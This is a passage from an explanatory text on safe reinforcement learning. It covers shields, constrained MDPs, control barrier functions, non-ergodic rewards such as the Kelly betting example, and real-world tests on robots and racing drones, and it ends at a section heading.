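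The finished shield blocks only actions that could exhaust the battery or leave the agent without a safe policy that is certain to reach the goal. The number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of states, but computing the shields for the tasks below took between 11 seconds and about eight minutes.

Ajdarów and colleagues tested the shield on POMCP, a planning program that chooses each action by simulating many possible futures. Unlike a standard reinforcement learner, POMCP has a model of its environment, but both estimate average results from samples. In four tasks, POMCP steered an underwater vehicle with a noisy position sensor and a battery of 12 to 20 units across a grid with ocean currents. In another, it drove an electric car through Manhattan, where traffic made energy use uncertain. The table gives percentages of 100 runs.

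| Task | Never ran out, with shield | Never ran out, no shield | Reached goal, with shield | Reached goal, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater, 8 × 8 | 100 | 61 | 98 | 60 |
| Underwater, 12 × 12 | 100 | 8 | 92 | 7 |
| Underwater, 16 × 16 | 100 | 4 | 87 | 3 |
| Underwater, 20 × 20 | 100 | 6 | 87 | 5 |
| Manhattan | 100 | 99 | 50 | 56 |

The comparison gives the shield an advantage. Ajdarów and colleagues acknowledge that plain POMCP does not take the battery level into account, and it received no larger penalty for running out of battery than for failing to reach the goal for any other reason. A larger penalty might have improved its results on the grids.

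Ajdarów and colleagues attribute the shielded agent's lower success rate in Manhattan to a quick route that the shield rules out because it carries a small risk of running out. This is plausible, but with 100 runs each, chance could easily account for the difference between 50 and 56. A true failure rate of up to about 3% would also be compatible with 100 runs without an empty battery. The much stronger claim that the shielded agent never runs out depends on the proof, which holds only if the model includes everything the currents and the traffic can do.

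In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) compute shields for parts of a model and combine them, which makes larger problems manageable. One of their tasks is a rover with noisy position and battery sensors. For a version with 4,609 states, computing a single shield exceeded the time limit, while the combined shield took 860 seconds. They warn that a shielded agent may still violate its requirement if the model's possible transitions differ from the real ones.

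Keeping the battery charged is harder when the chargers move. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026), an agent had to visit one of two moving charging stations in every 90-step window, even while learning. It met this requirement 99.56% of the time, a good record but not an absolute guarantee.

### Money that multiplies

A trader who runs out of capital has to stop, just as a drone does when its battery is empty. But a trader's profits and losses usually grow with the amount invested, which makes the average misleading in another way.

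In a game where a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails, the average factor is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A player who gets equal numbers of both therefore loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

A player who starts with 100 has four equally likely outcomes after two rounds: 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, although three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds, the average is about 13,000, but a typical player has about 0.5 and only 14% of players are ahead. A few players with very large winnings account for nearly all of the average, and such players become rarer as the game goes on.

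Suppose the player can choose what fraction F of their wealth to stake each round. Each round then multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.05F and typical wealth by the square root of (1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F).

| Fraction staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Growth of typical wealth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.5% | +0.4% |
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.6% |
| 50% | +2.5% | 0 |
| 75% | +3.75% | −1.9% |
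| 100% | +5% | −5.1% |

Maximising expected wealth means staking everything in every round. Typical wealth grows fastest with a stake of 25%, the amount given by the Kelly criterion, and shrinks with any stake above 50%.

### What PPO learned to bet

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained PPO to choose how much to stake, using default settings, 100,000 episodes and the change in wealth as the reward. They then ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting each run with a wealth of 100. The median final wealth was 0.00025, equivalent to a loss of about 1.3% a round, while the mean was 115.

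The policy did better on its own objective than these figures suggest. When Baumann and colleagues ran it a million times, mean wealth was about 48,000, because the larger sample included some of the rare huge winners. Such winners had also appeared in training, where PPO learned to assign a high value to the bets that produced them. The 100 evaluation runs were too few to show the policy's high mean, but they did show what would happen to almost anyone who used it.

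Next, the researchers replaced the reward with the change in the *logarithm* of wealth:

reward = log(new wealth) − log(old wealth)

With this reward, the penalty for halving one's wealth equals the reward for doubling it. The sum of the rewards measures the growth of a single player's wealth over time, so the stake with the highest expected return is now the one that makes typical wealth grow fastest. The same algorithm then reached a median of 5,645 and a mean of 15,883 over 100 runs. This was far better than before, but well short of the roughly 50,000 that a constant stake of 25% would typically produce. In some training runs, the agent got stuck never betting.

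The logarithm suits this game because gains and losses are proportional to wealth. For games with unknown rules, Baumann and colleagues estimate a transformation from data. They measure how the size of the changes depends on current wealth, then rescale wealth so that the changes are about equally large at every level. In the coin game, they learned a transformation from a single run with everything staked, and PPO using it achieved a median of about 17,500.

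The method was also tested on two standard control tasks, using a simpler learning algorithm and changing the machine's dimensions between training and testing. The transformation helped slightly in balancing a pole on a cart. In reaching a point with a robot arm, only the agent with the transformation coped with a longer arm. Each task had five runs, so this is early evidence that the idea is useful beyond betting.

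Even the best stake does not guarantee a minimum level of wealth. A player who always stakes 25% has a 31% chance of being behind after 100 rounds, and a 45–50% chance of falling to half their starting wealth at some point. If a lender closes accounts that fall that far, nearly half of players who follow the Kelly criterion will lose theirs. Maximizing expected log wealth does not enforce a hard constraint of this kind.

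### When the average and the individual part ways

The coin game has a *non-ergodic reward process*, meaning that the average reward across many agents differs from the average a single agent gets over a long time. Researchers also call environments with traps non-ergodic, but that is a different property. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a review by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), explains how the two properties are related. It proves that the two averages agree in the long run if the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, each reward depends only on the current transition, and the policy always settles into the same group of states without cycling through them in a fixed order.

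The coin game violates these conditions because the reward depends on everything the player has won or lost so far. Including wealth in the state doesn't help, since wealth never settles into a stable range. The conditions can also fail if the environment changes over time, for instance because other agents are still learning. They can fail too if different runs can get permanently stuck in different parts of the state space.

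The review's opening example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery minus 1 per step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

Maximising expected return causes less trouble in this example than in the coin game. If we add up the expected points over all planned trips and count nothing after the robot is destroyed, the safe route has the higher total from the 23rd trip on, so an agent that maximises expected return over a long enough period would choose it. In the coin game, staking everything maximises expected wealth however many rounds are played. Maximising the average reward per step over an unlimited time, a common alternative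 to discounting, does not solve this problem, because it still averages over all players first.

The review covers two remedies besides the learned transformation. In *Beyond expected value* (2025), the agent maximises a weighted mix of expected return and the growth rate of a single run, which it estimates from the rewards it observes. Another approach repeats the same choice many times within each training episode, so that the agent's gains and losses compound. All three led to better betting than standard training.

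Researchers have tried these remedies only on fairly simple problems. The learned transformation needs a whole run of returns before each update. It depends only on the return so far, but in complex environments it should probably also depend on the agent's state and actions. The weighted mix currently works only with a limited set of discrete actions, and someone has to choose the weight. There is no established way to measure how non-ergodic a task is, so a designer cannot easily tell whether it needs a remedy.

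### Behaviour close to exhaustion

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies how the best policy behaves as a resource runs low. In its model, rewards add to or reduce a budget, and the run ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent cannot lose more than it has, so with a budget of 1, a loss of 10 counts as a loss of 1. The paper calls this *limited liability*, after the rule that protects shareholders from a company's debts.

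They prove that the budget and the number of steps remaining change the agent's attitude to risk, even though it always maximises expected reward:

- With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest average reward, since it cannot go bankrupt in the time left.
- With a small budget and many steps to go, it tends to play safe, because bankruptcy would cost it all later rewards.
- With a small budget and few steps to go, it tends to gamble, because it has little future to lose and does not bear the full loss.

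In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. An agent with unlimited funds would always choose silver, which earns $1 on average compared with nothing for gold. An agent with $1 and a single round would end with $2 if it chose silver, but with either $11 or nothing if it chose gold, an average of $5.50. With three rounds, starting with gold still gives a higher expected final budget, $6.88 compared with $6.50, but with ten rounds it is better to start with silver.

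If the agent's owner has to cover the rest of the loss, the gamble is bad for the owner. Increasing the listed loss has no effect in this model, because an agent with $1 loses $1 whether the listed loss is $10 or $1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the designer can instead steer the agent away from an outcome by raising the rewards for a safe action, provided that this action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one.

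This result applies when the budget caps the penalty along with every other loss, so it is consistent with the theorem that a large enough penalty makes optimal policies safe. If the designer subtracts a separate 10-point penalty for bankruptcy, whatever the budget, silver becomes the better first choice in the three-round game too.

The proofs assume a single resource, known probabilities and rewards, and an agent that plans perfectly. They do not cover how an agent learns, so we cannot use them to predict how often a PPO agent with a nearly empty battery would gamble. They do give a reason to test agents that are low on the resource shortly before an episode ends.

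Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin problem to five language models from 2024 and 2025, telling them to maximise expected returns. With three rounds and time to think, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. The reasoning models also switched to silver when told to answer the three-round question quickly. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gambled because they calculated that a loss could not take them below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted the full loss but justified the gamble by the chance of having more money for the later rounds.

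## Methods that do guarantee safety and what they assume

A designer has to extend standard reinforcement learning to guarantee safety. For the weakest guarantee, the designer only has to measure a second quantity besides reward and limit its average. Stronger guarantees also require knowledge about the environment before training starts.

### A limit on the average cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost cₜ to each step, such as 1 for every step on which a robot is too close to a person. The agent's problem is then

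maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

and d is the limit. The Lagrangian method combines both quantities in a single score:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

While λ is fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc, so a standard algorithm such as PPO can improve the policy. The method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ with the update rule from the section on simulated experiments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a "learned price of constraint violation". The method doesn't require a model of the environment, which is partly why it is so popular.

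The guarantee covers only the average cost, because C(π) is an average. It also covers only the outcome of training, since the agent may exceed the limit while λ is too low. Even the final policy may exceed the limit, because training may not converge. Suppose a robot has a fast route with a return of 20 and a cost of 40, and a slow route with a return of 10 and a cost of 10. If the limit is 25, the best policy takes each route half the time. But the fast route scores higher when λ is below 1/3, and the slow route scores higher when λ is above it. As λ moves up and down around 1/3, the agent keeps switching between routes and never settles on the mixture.

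Better cost estimates would not fix this. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the λ that minimises the score jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even if the cost is known exactly.

According to *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the usual proofs deal with the switching by covering a *mixture policy*, which stores every policy from training and picks one at random for use. In the example, the mixture meets the limit on average, but half of the stored policies have a cost of 40. In practice, designers deploy only the final policy, which the proofs do not cover.

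Lu and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. With enough weight on this penalty, a policy that mixes the two routes scores higher than one that always takes the same route, so training can settle on it. They prove that the final policy comes within any chosen error ε of both the best return and the limit. The computation grows in proportion to 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes up to 64 times as much. The proof covers policies stored in tables and some simple parametric ones, but not neural networks. With neural networks, the method did about as well on Safety-Gymnasium as the established constrained algorithms.

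### Working backwards from a collision

To prevent violations in every run, the agent needs a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions before it takes them. A shield does this using a model of the environment. An absolute shield is simpler than a probabilistic one because its model has to specify only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

In this grid, adapted from the example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone can fly north (up) or east (right). A south-westerly wind may turn either move into a diagonal one, up and to the right. The cells marked # are a building, and the air beyond the grid is free of obstacles.

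```
      1  2  3  4  5
D     .  .  .  .  .
C     .  .  .  .  #
B     .  .  .  x  #
A     .  .  y  x  #
```

The calculation starts with the collision cells and works backwards:

1. Put all collision cells in the dangerous set.
2. Add every cell from which *each* action has at least one possible result in the dangerous set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The first pass adds the cells marked x. From 4B, flying east hits the building, and flying north hits it if the wind blows. Cell 4C stays off the list because flying north from there leads to 4D or 5D, both free. The second pass adds 3A, marked y. Cell 3A is two columns from the building, but the wind can carry the drone from there to 4B whichever way it flies. A third pass adds no cells.

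The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a dangerous cell. In 4C the drone may fly only north. In 2A it may not fly east, although the next cell is empty and a crash would be at least three moves away. Every cell outside the dangerous set has at least one allowed action, and allowed actions lead only to cells outside the set. A drone that starts in one of these cells therefore never hits the building, even if an untrained neural network picks its actions at random.

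The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which works with versions of PPO that accept such a list. A *post-shield* replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing program, but the designer must credit the reward to the action the drone actually took, or the agent will learn that its unsafe choice was a good one.

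### Shields based on probabilities

If the wind could blow from any side, every cell near a building might become dangerous, and the drone could hardly move. Designers then fall back on probabilities. Let x_h(s) be the lowest achievable risk of a collision within h steps from state s. It is 1 in a collision state, and x₀(s) is 0 everywhere else. For larger h,

x_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) x_{h−1}(s′)

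The sum runs over the possible next states s′. It is the risk of taking action a and flying as safely as possible afterwards, and the shield allows the action if this risk is at most a threshold ε. If the wind blows on 5% of moves and the horizon h is long enough to pass the building, the risks are as follows:

| Cell | Risk if the drone flies north | Risk if it flies east |
|---|---|---|
| 2A | 0 | 0.24% |
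| 3A | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 3B | 0 | 4.75% |
| 4A | 9.75% | 100% |
| 4B | 5% | 100% |
| 4C | 0 | 95% |

With a threshold of 5%, the drone may fly east from 3B and pass closer to the building. No action is allowed in 4A. The drone cannot get there from a permitted state, but the model could be wrong, so the designer needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky action.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time an emergency procedure takes. Without a time limit, a small risk that recurs at every step would become a certainty, and the probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as the absolute one.

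### Small risks that add up

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that must keep its risk of failure within 10% over four steps. Action A is safe, and action B fails 10% of the time. At the first step the shield allows B, because the agent could still stay within the limit by choosing A from then on. If the agent survives, the shield allows B again for the same reason. An agent that takes B four times fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, although the shield approved every action. Heck and colleagues prove that, for this reason, standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit.

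Könighofer and colleagues knew about this but kept the rule because they found the alternatives worse. A shield that counts past risks is hard to compute and restricts the agent because of dangers that have already passed. A shield that never allows B can block every action in other environments.

Two later methods do keep the total within the limit. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the remaining risk allowance part of the state. Whenever the agent acts, it divides its allowance among the possible next states. The average of the new allowances, weighted by probability, must not exceed the old one, and no state may get less than the lowest risk achievable from it. A failure state needs an allowance of 100%. An agent with an allowance of 10% that takes B must therefore satisfy

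0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × (new allowance) ≤ 10%

so its new allowance is zero, and it has to choose A from then on. With a starting allowance of 19%, it could take B twice.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the limit during both training and use, over any length of time, and that the best policy under the shield comes arbitrarily close to the best one the limit permits. The method requires a finite number of states and the exact probabilities of all moves that matter for safety. The usual way to solve the recursion approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early makes the environment look safer than it is. The method therefore uses slower algorithms that give an upper bound. *ProSh* (2025) attaches a similar budget to each state without assuming a known model, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits only the expected cost.

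*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own risk limit, with the limits adding up to no more than the total allowed. For endless runs, the limits shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Equal limits would be too strict in the four-step example, since 2.5% per step rules out B altogether. In practice, the method subtracts only each action's immediate risk from the remaining budget. When both methods were given the true probabilities, RECREG earned more reward than the 2025 shield in all four test environments, probably because dividing up an allowance gives the agent many more choices to learn. Each method's measured safety was slightly below the target in one environment (95.1% instead of 96% for RECREG), within the margin of error.

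RECREG can also estimate the probabilities from experience, but the guarantee then starts late. The theorem requires the agent to have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

(H/ε′)² × S × log(A S/δ)

where H is the horizon, ε′ the tolerated error, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. With 50 states, four actions, a horizon of 20, an error of 1% and a δ of 5%, this comes to about 1.7 billion tries each, ignoring constant factors. They include the actions that the shield is supposed to prevent, so a drone would have to gather this experience in a simulator.

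### Barriers for continuous motion

For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, a function h that is zero or more in safe positions and negative in unsafe ones. A common choice is the distance between the robot's edge and the nearest obstacle. The robot's velocity v at position q must then satisfy

∇h(q) · v ≥ −α h(q)

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves, and α is a positive constant. With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from a wall may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, and a robot 20 centimetres away at up to 0.1 metres per second. Because h can shrink no faster than α times its current value, it never reaches zero.

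A *safety filter* changes the agent's chosen velocity as little as possible to satisfy the inequality. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the wall, and the agent wants to move towards it at 2 metres per second while also moving along it at 1. The filter cuts the approach to 0.5 and leaves the sideways motion alone. With a single inequality, this takes one line of arithmetic:

v_safe = v + a (b − a · v) / |a|², with a = ∇h(q) and b = −α h(q), whenever a · v < b

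The proof assumes that the robot moves at the filtered velocity. A heavy robot cannot slow from 2 metres per second to 0.5 instantly, so its designer has to include the braking distance in h or in the model. The inequality also describes continuous motion, but a computer sends commands at intervals. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple model of motion that the resulting error disappears as the intervals get shorter, and treats intervals of up to about a hundredth of a second as short enough.

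This Caltech team wanted a humanoid robot to keep the benefits of a filter without running one, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make filters hard to use on humanoids. During training in a simulator, a filter corrected the agent's actions, and a penalty discouraged actions that needed correcting. The team first tested this on a simulated agent crossing a room with obstacles. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal in 1,000 random rooms.

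| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, an agent that had trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent with no safety training, because it had never experienced the results of its own bad choices. Removing a shield after training may therefore leave an agent more dangerous than one that never had a shield. The penalty alone accounted for most of the safety improvement, and adding the filter helped more when random disturbances affected the motion (91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone).

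The team then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when the operator commanded it to walk straight at them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps, on which a robot trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. These results are encouraging, but the robot has no formal guarantee because nothing enforces the inequality on the real hardware.

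### What a filter costs in performance

Engineers often assume that a filter makes an agent safer at the price of worse results. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, from a team mainly at Princeton, proves that it need not. The theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which steps in only if an action could take the agent out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. Training with such a filter has three properties:

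- The agent never fails during training, whatever algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges here.
- The best policy the agent can learn, run with the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the agent faces an ordinary MDP in which every policy is safe. A perfect filter also leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the agent can still choose the best one.

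The theorem guarantees only that the filter causes no loss relative to the best safe policy, which may earn less than the best policy overall. On the slippery cliff in the section on penalties, the edge path earned −14.1 on average and the safe row −15. A perfect filter would force the agent onto the safe row, so the agent would avoid all falls but earn about 0.9 points less per trip.

The proof assumes that every run starts in the safe region, that the environment does not change, that rewards are bounded and that a perfect filter exists. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. According to the Princeton team, exact methods do not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, which is enough for an object's position and velocity in space but not also for its tilt and rotation. The Safety-Gymnasium robots in the team's experiments have more than 40, so the team trained neural networks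 to approximate the filter.

A filter that relied on a network's estimate of whether a state was safe allowed some violations. Another filter simulated each proposed action, followed by an emergency manoeuvre from a network, and allowed the action only if the simulated car stopped without crashing. This filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Its guarantee depends on the simulator being accurate and a parked car being safe. The guarantee holds even when the network is wrong, because the filter rejects any action whose simulated emergency manoeuvre fails.

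### Learning the dynamics without accidents

All these methods need to know how the environment responds to actions, and an agent can learn this safely only if it starts with some prior knowledge. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) presents an early method and states this requirement explicitly. The agent learned to balance a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall, but it started with a policy that already worked near the upright position and extended the safe region from there.

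Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, go further with an algorithm called SageDynX, which learns in one continuous run without resets. It works roughly as follows:

1. Keep a set of all models of the dynamics that fit the measurements so far.
2. Consider only plans that are safe under *every* model in the set and that end in a region known to be safe.
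3. Among those plans, choose one that leads somewhere the models still disagree, preferably close to a route that promises high reward.
4. Follow the plan until a useful measurement comes in, discard the models that no longer fit, and plan again.
5. Stop exploring when the reward that is certain under all models is close to the highest reward that any of them promises.

As the set of models shrinks, more plans pass the test in step 2, and the agent can move faster or closer to obstacles. It must always have a safe way back to the known region, but it doesn't have to go back. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it never violates a constraint, and after a finite time it finds a policy close to the best one it can reach safely. The proof rests on these assumptions:

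- The unknown dynamics are smooth, and the designer knows a limit on how complicated they can be.
- A small change in the state or action has a limited effect on the next state and the reward.
- The agent starts in a known safe region, where a backup policy can keep it forever and from which it can reach any other point of the region.
- The possible information from new measurements grows slowly enough for learning to finish, as it does with common statistical models.
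- Inside the safe region, the agent already knows the dynamics to within a small error.
- Random disturbances never exceed a known size.

These assumptions exclude the environments used in the impossibility proofs in the section on trial and error. Those environments had no safe place to wait and no way to approach the danger gradually. Under these assumptions, the agent can stay in the safe region and learn about the surroundings from its edge.

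In simulations of a racing car and of a drone disturbed by air currents, SageDynX's total deviation from the ideal path was about a tenth that of a method that explored first and optimised later. Planning took about 32 milliseconds per step for the car, fast enough for real use. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst possible disturbance may make the agent too cautious, and that the guarantee of good performance covers only a limited time ahead. The agent also can't find a safe policy if every series of gradual changes leading to it passes through unsafe policies.

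In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a related method that requires each new policy to meet a cost limit in many sampled models at once. They prove that with high probability the expected cost stays under the limit in every training episode. A real remote-controlled race car used the method to improve its route around a pile of tyres and stayed within its cost limit throughout, whereas a version that relied on average estimates incurred higher costs. The car had already learned from recorded drives, and it used neural networks, which the proof does not cover. The method also needs someone to return the car to the start after each episode.

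### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the model may be wrong. If the wind in the drone grid blows on 15% of moves instead of 5%, flying east from 3B carries a risk of 12.75%, and a shield with a 5% threshold will still allow it. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield gives no protection in a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless, and they list obtaining a reliable model among the open problems. A wrong probability does not affect an absolute shield, which fails only if something happens that the model excludes. Designers can make it more robust by allowing for more possible events, but each addition makes the shield more restrictive.

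A shield also cannot correct a misread camera image. It can keep the drone out of every state labelled "collision", but if the vision system mistakes a glass wall for open sky, the shield checks the wrong state. The designer can include sensor failures in the model with some probability, or track every state the agent could be in, as the battery shields in the previous section do. Both methods work only for errors the designer has anticipated, and estimating how often a neural network misreads an image involves the same problem of rare events as testing the policy.

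Shields can speed up learning as well as slow it down. An agent may learn something useful from unsafe states, and a shield that keeps replacing its actions can disrupt its learning. But in the drone experiments, the shields that allowed a little risk made learning faster. Training with the simulation-based filter was also much faster in one of the Princeton tasks, because the agent spent no time driving into walls. However, the Princeton theorem rules out a lasting loss of performance only for a perfect filter. A filter that is too strict can permanently exclude the best safe policy.

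The least well answered objection is that shields require too much computation. The time to compute a shield is proportional to the number of states, which multiplies with each new variable. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10¹² cells for six variables and 10²⁴ for twelve. Learning also becomes harder as variables are added. In one common setting, with a tolerated error of 0.1, each additional state variable multiplies SageDynX's proven limit on the number of measurements by about five. Könighofer and colleagues reply that a shield can ignore everything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, and that current methods handle billions of states. For larger problems, designers can approximate the shield with a neural network, but they usually lose the safety guarantee.

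### What a drone, a factory robot and a trading agent could meet

A robot arm in a fenced cell comes closest to meeting the assumptions. Its manufacturer knows how it moves and how quickly it can brake, the obstacles stay where they are, and standing still is normally safe. An absolute guarantee that the arm won't hit the fence is realistic if someone also limits the weight it carries. If people can walk into the cell, the guarantee also depends on a maximum walking speed and on a sensor that reliably detects them in time, which is harder to prove than the speed limit.

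A drone's designer can map the buildings and measure how the drone responds to its controls. The operator can ground it in strong winds, which makes it plausible to assume a limit on disturbances, though a sudden gust may still exceed that limit. The drone can't stay safely in the air indefinitely because its battery runs down, so it must always be able to reach a landing site. A guarantee that the drone won't hit buildings while the wind stays within a stated limit seems achievable. For collisions with other aircraft, a designer can expect at most a probabilistic guarantee, and the probabilities would have to come from traffic data.

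Most of these assumptions do not hold for a trading agent. Prices can jump, so the dynamics are not smooth and losses in a single step have no reliable limit. The market's behaviour changes over time, partly in response to the agent's own trades. Stopping is not safe either, because the agent still owns what it has bought and may find no buyer at an acceptable price. The agent can still guarantee limits on its own actions. A shield that blocks any order above a certain size needs no model of the market. If the agent spends at most 10% of its capital on shares, never borrows or sells short, and never reinvests, it cannot lose more than that 10%. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 2% would require a model of how far prices can fall before the agent can sell.

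## Robots, drones and other systems in the real world

A designer without a reliable model of the environment can still train a policy, run it on a real machine and count the failures. Some policies with no safety guarantee have performed impressively in such tests.

### Learning on the machine itself

An agent that learns on real hardware doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulator, but its mistakes have physical consequences. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta of Carnegie Mellon University deliberately crashed a small drone into obstacles 11,500 times.

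The drone took off in one of 20 indoor environments, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and tried another direction. In 40 hours of flying, it collided about every 13 seconds. The researchers labelled the images from well before each collision as safe for flying forward and the last images as unsafe, and trained a neural network to tell them apart. When the drone flies with the trained network, the network rates the left side, the whole and the right side of the camera image, and the drone turns towards the side rated safer.

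The drone's network learns from labelled images instead of rewards, so strictly speaking this is not reinforcement learning. But the drone learned about danger as a standard agent does, by experiencing it. A cheap, replaceable hull protected its rotors, and without the hull the drone could not have recovered from many of its collisions.

After those crashes, the drone flew much better but still crashed. Its average distance before hitting something ranged from 22 to 115 metres across six test environments. It flew further in all six than a drone that estimated distances from its camera image, but human pilots who saw only the camera image flew further than it did in four.

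Robots now learn from far fewer mistakes, partly because they start with human demonstrations. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) had a robot arm learn to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot. They counted an unsafe event when the arm entered a forbidden area of the motherboard or pressed too hard. They trained each method on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions.

The SEVI method checks every action before a robot arm carries it out. A neural network estimates the risk that the action will lead to a violation and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little evidence, a recovery policy takes over and moves the arm to a safer position. The recovery policy learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm back to safety.

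| Method | Safety mechanism | Unsafe events per session | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | None | 56 | 71% |
| SAC | None | 49 | 61% |
| SAC-C | Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| SQRL | Recovery if the risk is high | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without the evidence check | Recovery if the risk is high | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | Recovery if the risk is high or the evidence thin | 15 | 83% |

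The arm had an unsafe event every three to four minutes with the two standard methods and about every 12 minutes with SEVI, which also learned the task best. Most of SEVI's advantage over SQRL came from intervening when the risk estimate was based on little evidence.

SEVI cannot learn about danger without examples of it, so the researchers had to supply recordings of failures before training began. Its risk network detected 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but only 57% after the researchers added distracting objects or rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI gives no formal guarantee because both the risk network and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

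### Racing drones trained in simulation

Policies trained in a simulator can be very good at drone racing. *SkyDreamer* (2025) reports that autonomous drones first beat human champions in 2023. Another team has since won a competition run by an outside organiser, using a single low-cost camera to see the track.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with PPO entirely in simulation, against opponents that included earlier versions of itself and policies from other training methods. The researchers then raced it on real 220-gram drones at up to 22 metres per second, in some races against a five-time Swiss champion. Each race was three laps through seven gates, and a drone that crashed was out of the race. The table shows the average share of the race that a drone completed.

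| Race | Policy: trials | Policy: share completed | Human: trials | Human: share completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Two policy drones | 6 | 100% | – | – |
| Three policy drones | 9 | 100% | – | – |
| Four policy drones | 12 | 91% | – | – |
| One policy drone against the human | 5 | 100% | 5 | 53% |
| Three policy drones against the human | 12 | 92% | 4 | 58% |

In the 33 trials with at most three drones, the policy always finished. Its best time for three laps alone was 16.1 seconds, compared with the champion's 17.1. The policy was therefore both faster and more reliable than an expert, although PPO guarantees neither. Geles and colleagues suggest that the champion crashed more often when racing opponents because he took increasing risks to catch up.

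A motion-capture system around the track supplied the drones' positions, which removed a major source of error. In *On Your Own* (2025), a drone without such equipment matched a champion pilot over three laps in varying light, but it was still much more vulnerable than the human when the two shared the track. *SkyDreamer* describes the champion-level systems of the time as chains of separate classical algorithms, so a learned policy alone does not explain their success.

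Cluttered spaces are harder to navigate. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a small drone, computing entirely on board, had to cross a room without touching anything. It succeeded on 14 of 17 flights across three arenas and did best among simple poles. With so few flights, the true failure rate could be from about 4% to 43%.

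Legged robots have had similar successes, such as the CBF-RL humanoid that walked around obstacles without a filter.

### Driving policies trained by self-play

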